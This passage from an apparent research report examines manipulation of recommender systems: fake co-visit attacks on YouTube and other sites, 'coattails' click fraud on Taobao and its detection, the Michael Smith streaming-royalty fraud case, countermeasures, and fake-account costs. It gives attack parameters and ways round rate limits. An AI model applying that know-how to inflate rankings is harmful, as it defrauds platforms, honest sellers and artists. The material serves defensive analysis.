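| Site | Places in the list | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 2,400 | Listed beside more than 200 other videos on average |
| eBay | 5 | 2,400 | Fewer anchors tried than on YouTube, and a smaller share succeeded |
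| Amazon | 4 | 3,000 | Reached some lists, but the count covers only slow-selling products |
| Yelp | 3 | 3,000 | Listed beside more than 20 other restaurants on average |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | Not stated | About 15 more lists on average |

On YouTube, the anchors for each target had more than 600,000 views in total. That figure counts past views, so it does not measure how many people saw the promoted video. The researchers chose anchors with 500 to 10,000 views because they lacked the resources to use more popular ones. They report no comparison group of untouched items, but a randomly chosen video is unlikely to appear beside 200 others by chance in three weeks.

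The attack did much better than some laboratory work would predict. Aiolli and colleagues found that data crawled from public pages was not enough to attack large datasets, yet Yang and colleagues used only public pages. Their target was easier because they only had to change the list beside one item, not a ranking computed for each person. They could also see their results, because the lists were open to any visitor. They checked the lists every 12 hours and dropped anchors that were not working, whereas RAGAN's designers doubted that a service would give an attacker regular feedback.

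The attack could also promote a target in personalized recommendations. Yang and colleagues opened 25 YouTube accounts as victims, gave each a viewing history, and found that more of the accounts were recommended the target as the number of fake co-visits grew. But Google had by then described a new deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and they said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. Their results are good evidence about simple systems that count co-visits, but weaker evidence about the neural recommenders in the earlier sections.

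### Sellers who attach products to best-sellers

Sellers on Taobao use groups of accounts to click on both popular products and one poor product, creating a false link between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call this the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. IndirectAD links its trigger item to its target item in much the same way.

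*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as common on Taobao. Its detector, GFDN, looks for groups rather than odd individuals. It starts with an (α, β)-core, the users and items that remain after repeatedly removing every user with fewer than α items and every item with fewer than β users.

In the paper's example, three fraudsters click on the same three popular products and one poor one. With α = 4 and β = 3, the core includes the fraudsters, because each clicked on four products, and the poor product, because three users clicked on it. It excludes an honest customer who clicked on only two products. Real enthusiasts can also form a tight group, so GFDN does not treat everyone in a core as a fraudster. It records which cores each account and product belong to for many values of α and β, and learns from labelled examples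 how much weight to give these memberships alongside other features, such as the number of purchases.

GFDN detects the coattails attack by classifying individual clicks as real or fake. The platform can then delete a fake click and keep the rest of the account's history, which matters if the account belongs to a real shopper. GFDN's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clicks that are fake with the share of fake clicks it finds, was at least 13.83% higher than those of earlier methods.

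GFDN might miss small attacks because it assumes that fraudsters click on more items than most people. AlignPoison's fake accounts have at most four items in their histories, so they would drop out of every core with α above 4.

Two of the GFDN paper's authors list Alibaba, Taobao's owner, as their employer. That connection helps explain how they could test on the platform's own data, but also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. Neither paper's account of the attack gives a figure for how far the poor products rose. The Taobao research is therefore evidence that sellers attempt this kind of manipulation and that people close to the platform take it seriously, but it doesn't show how well the manipulation works.

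A strange recommendation is not proof of an attack, since a poorly trained recommender can make bad suggestions from honest data. A platform cannot tell an attack from poor training by the clicks alone, so it needs evidence about the accounts, such as records of payment for the clicks.

Such evidence is harder to find when the accounts belong to real people. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes sellers who hire crowd workers to search for a product, browse, click on it and save it as a favourite. These workers are ordinary shoppers most of the time. The sellers expect a higher place in search results, but their expectation does not show that their rank changed. Caixin Global (2019) reported a related gap in the rules of the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu banned its partners from using automatic clicks, but the news app Qutoutiao got around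 the ban by paying people to engage with content.

### The prosecution of Michael Smith

The best-documented case of fake accounts on recommendation-driven services has little to do with recommendations. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and had automated accounts play them billions of times between 2017 and 2024. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

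The money came from royalties. In 2017, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for roughly half a cent per play:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 = $3,307 a day

Services pay royalties from a shared pool, so this money would otherwise have gone to other musicians. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). The indictment put the proceeds at more than $10 million. Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*).

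A Danish court had already sentenced another man in March 2024 to 18 months for using bots to inflate the stream counts of 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reports.

Unlike a promotion attack, Smith's scheme needed many songs with few plays each, because a sudden hit would attract attention. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. A seller who wants one camera recommended cannot spread the fake activity over thousands of products, so a check for sudden jumps in a single item's traffic should hinder that seller more than it hindered Smith. The check would still miss a small enough jump, and Xing and colleagues used about 65 views to link two new videos.

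The case also shows that detecting a fraud does not necessarily stop it. In March 2018, a distribution company told Smith that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of abuse, and in October it said it planned to remove his music. A streaming service reached the same conclusion in 2019. Smith denied everything each time, and according to the indictment, the scheme continued until 2024.

One streaming service's rules banned "artificially promoting Content" as well as inflating play counts, so a promotion attack would have broken them. But prosecutors in the Smith case could point to false names, false statements and a sum of money that went to the wrong people. Someone who pushed a song up the recommendations would cause a less definite loss, since nobody can say exactly which songs listeners should have seen instead.

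### Limits on what one account can do

Fake co-visits were cheap on YouTube partly because a script could generate thousands of them a day. Yang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to registered users and limiting how many co-visits each one can add to any pair of items. If an attacker has n accounts and the limit is c, the most that the attacker can add to a pair is

n × c

Some of the sites already did part of this. eBay strongly favoured registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts there. LinkedIn asked for so much personal information that they used five real people's accounts rather than create new ones. These requirements did not stop them, because each account could repeat its visits. If each account had been limited to one co-visit per pair, the ten eBay accounts could have added only ten co-visits and the LinkedIn accounts only five, both fewer than the 16 needed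 in the YouTube example.

A limit on requests from each internet address is a weaker control. None of the five sites used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that separate people from programs. Yang and colleagues suggest showing one to any address that makes more than, say, ten requests in five minutes. Their YouTube test needed about 33 page views in that time, so the limit would have triggered a CAPTCHA if all the traffic came from one machine, but not if it was divided among several addresses. Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

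Platforms can also withhold information. In simulations, showing view counts only in steps of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer calculate how many co-visits each anchor needed. The lists changed only 24 to 48 hours after the researchers' visits, and an operator could use such a delay to screen new activity before it affects anyone.

A list based on purchases costs more to manipulate than one based on views, because the attacker has to buy the products. Amazon replaced its "also viewed" list with a "bought together" list once a product had sold more than about five times in a certain period. Yang and colleagues did not attack the "bought together" lists for this reason.

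The requirement is less of an obstacle for a seller, who can refund people for buying the seller's own product. Taobao sellers have a reason to do this because the site often ranks search results by the number of items sold, according to Caixin Global. Linking that product to someone else's best-seller is more expensive. If the best-seller costs $20, 500 accounts have to spend $10,000 on it, and only the other seller could refund them.

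A platform can give new accounts no weight until they have been active for some months, a simple version of Resnick and Sami's influence limiter. Attackers then have to plan ahead and maintain their accounts, but honest new users also have to wait before their activity counts.

### What 500 accounts cost

At IndirectAD's rate of 0.05% of users, an attacker would need 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, assuming the attack still works at that size. The price of those accounts depends on what the platform requires of each one.

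The lowest published price comes from Xing and colleagues, who found 10,000 YouTube subscribers on sale for $30 in 2013. This price is a minimum because it buys only one action from each account, without control of the account.

The Smith indictment gives a more realistic cost for accounts that need a paid plan. From about 2020 to 2023, Smith moved $1.3 million into debit cards for his accounts, or roughly $27,000 a month. The cost per account depends on how many he ran, so the table uses both his peak of 10,000 and his earlier total of 1,040.

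| What the attacker pays for | Price per account | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One bought subscription, 2013 | $0.003 | $1.50 |
| A paid account for one month, if Smith had 10,000 | $2.71 | About $1,350 |
| A paid account for one month, if Smith had 1,040 | $26 | About $13,000 |
| A paid account for six months, to outlast a waiting period | $16 to $156 | About $8,100 to $78,000 |

These sums leave out what Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to open the accounts. They also assume that all the card money went to subscriptions.

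In an earlier example, a target hit rate of 1% on a service with a million users led to 200 sales. One month of paid accounts would then cost about $7 to $65 per sale, which could be worthwhile for someone selling cameras but not paperbacks. A six-month wait would raise the cost to about $40 to $390 per sale. By Smith's own estimate, each of his accounts earned $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month, so the same fees were a minor expense and could not deter him as they might deter a small shop.

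### Knowing where a record came from

A classifier's owner may know every supplier of its training images. The owner can then record which supplier provided each image and store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hashes would reveal whether someone had stamped yellow squares on images of stop signs after they were approved. It would not reveal squares that a supplier added before delivery, but once the owner found one such image, they could use the records to find the others from that supplier.

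The platform records interaction data itself, including when each click reached its server and which account sent it, so it has less need for a fingerprint of the file. It can instead check for a token that shows the click came from the site's own page. This check would have blocked the forged requests used by Xing and colleagues, but not the fake co-visits, which came from real visits to real pages.

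An online shop receives new clicks from strangers every day, so its owner can't check the data once and then keep it fixed, as the owner of an image dataset can. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports an accuracy of 98.16% for a fraud detection system deployed on Alibaba's Taobao, although high accuracy is easy to reach when most activity is honest.

When a seller pays a real customer to place an order, the account, click and payment are all genuine, and only their agreement, made outside the platform, makes the order fake. According to Digital Commerce 360, Alibaba's delivery company, Cainiao, dropped a shipping firm that had helped merchants create fake orders, and said it would put more resources into offline investigations.
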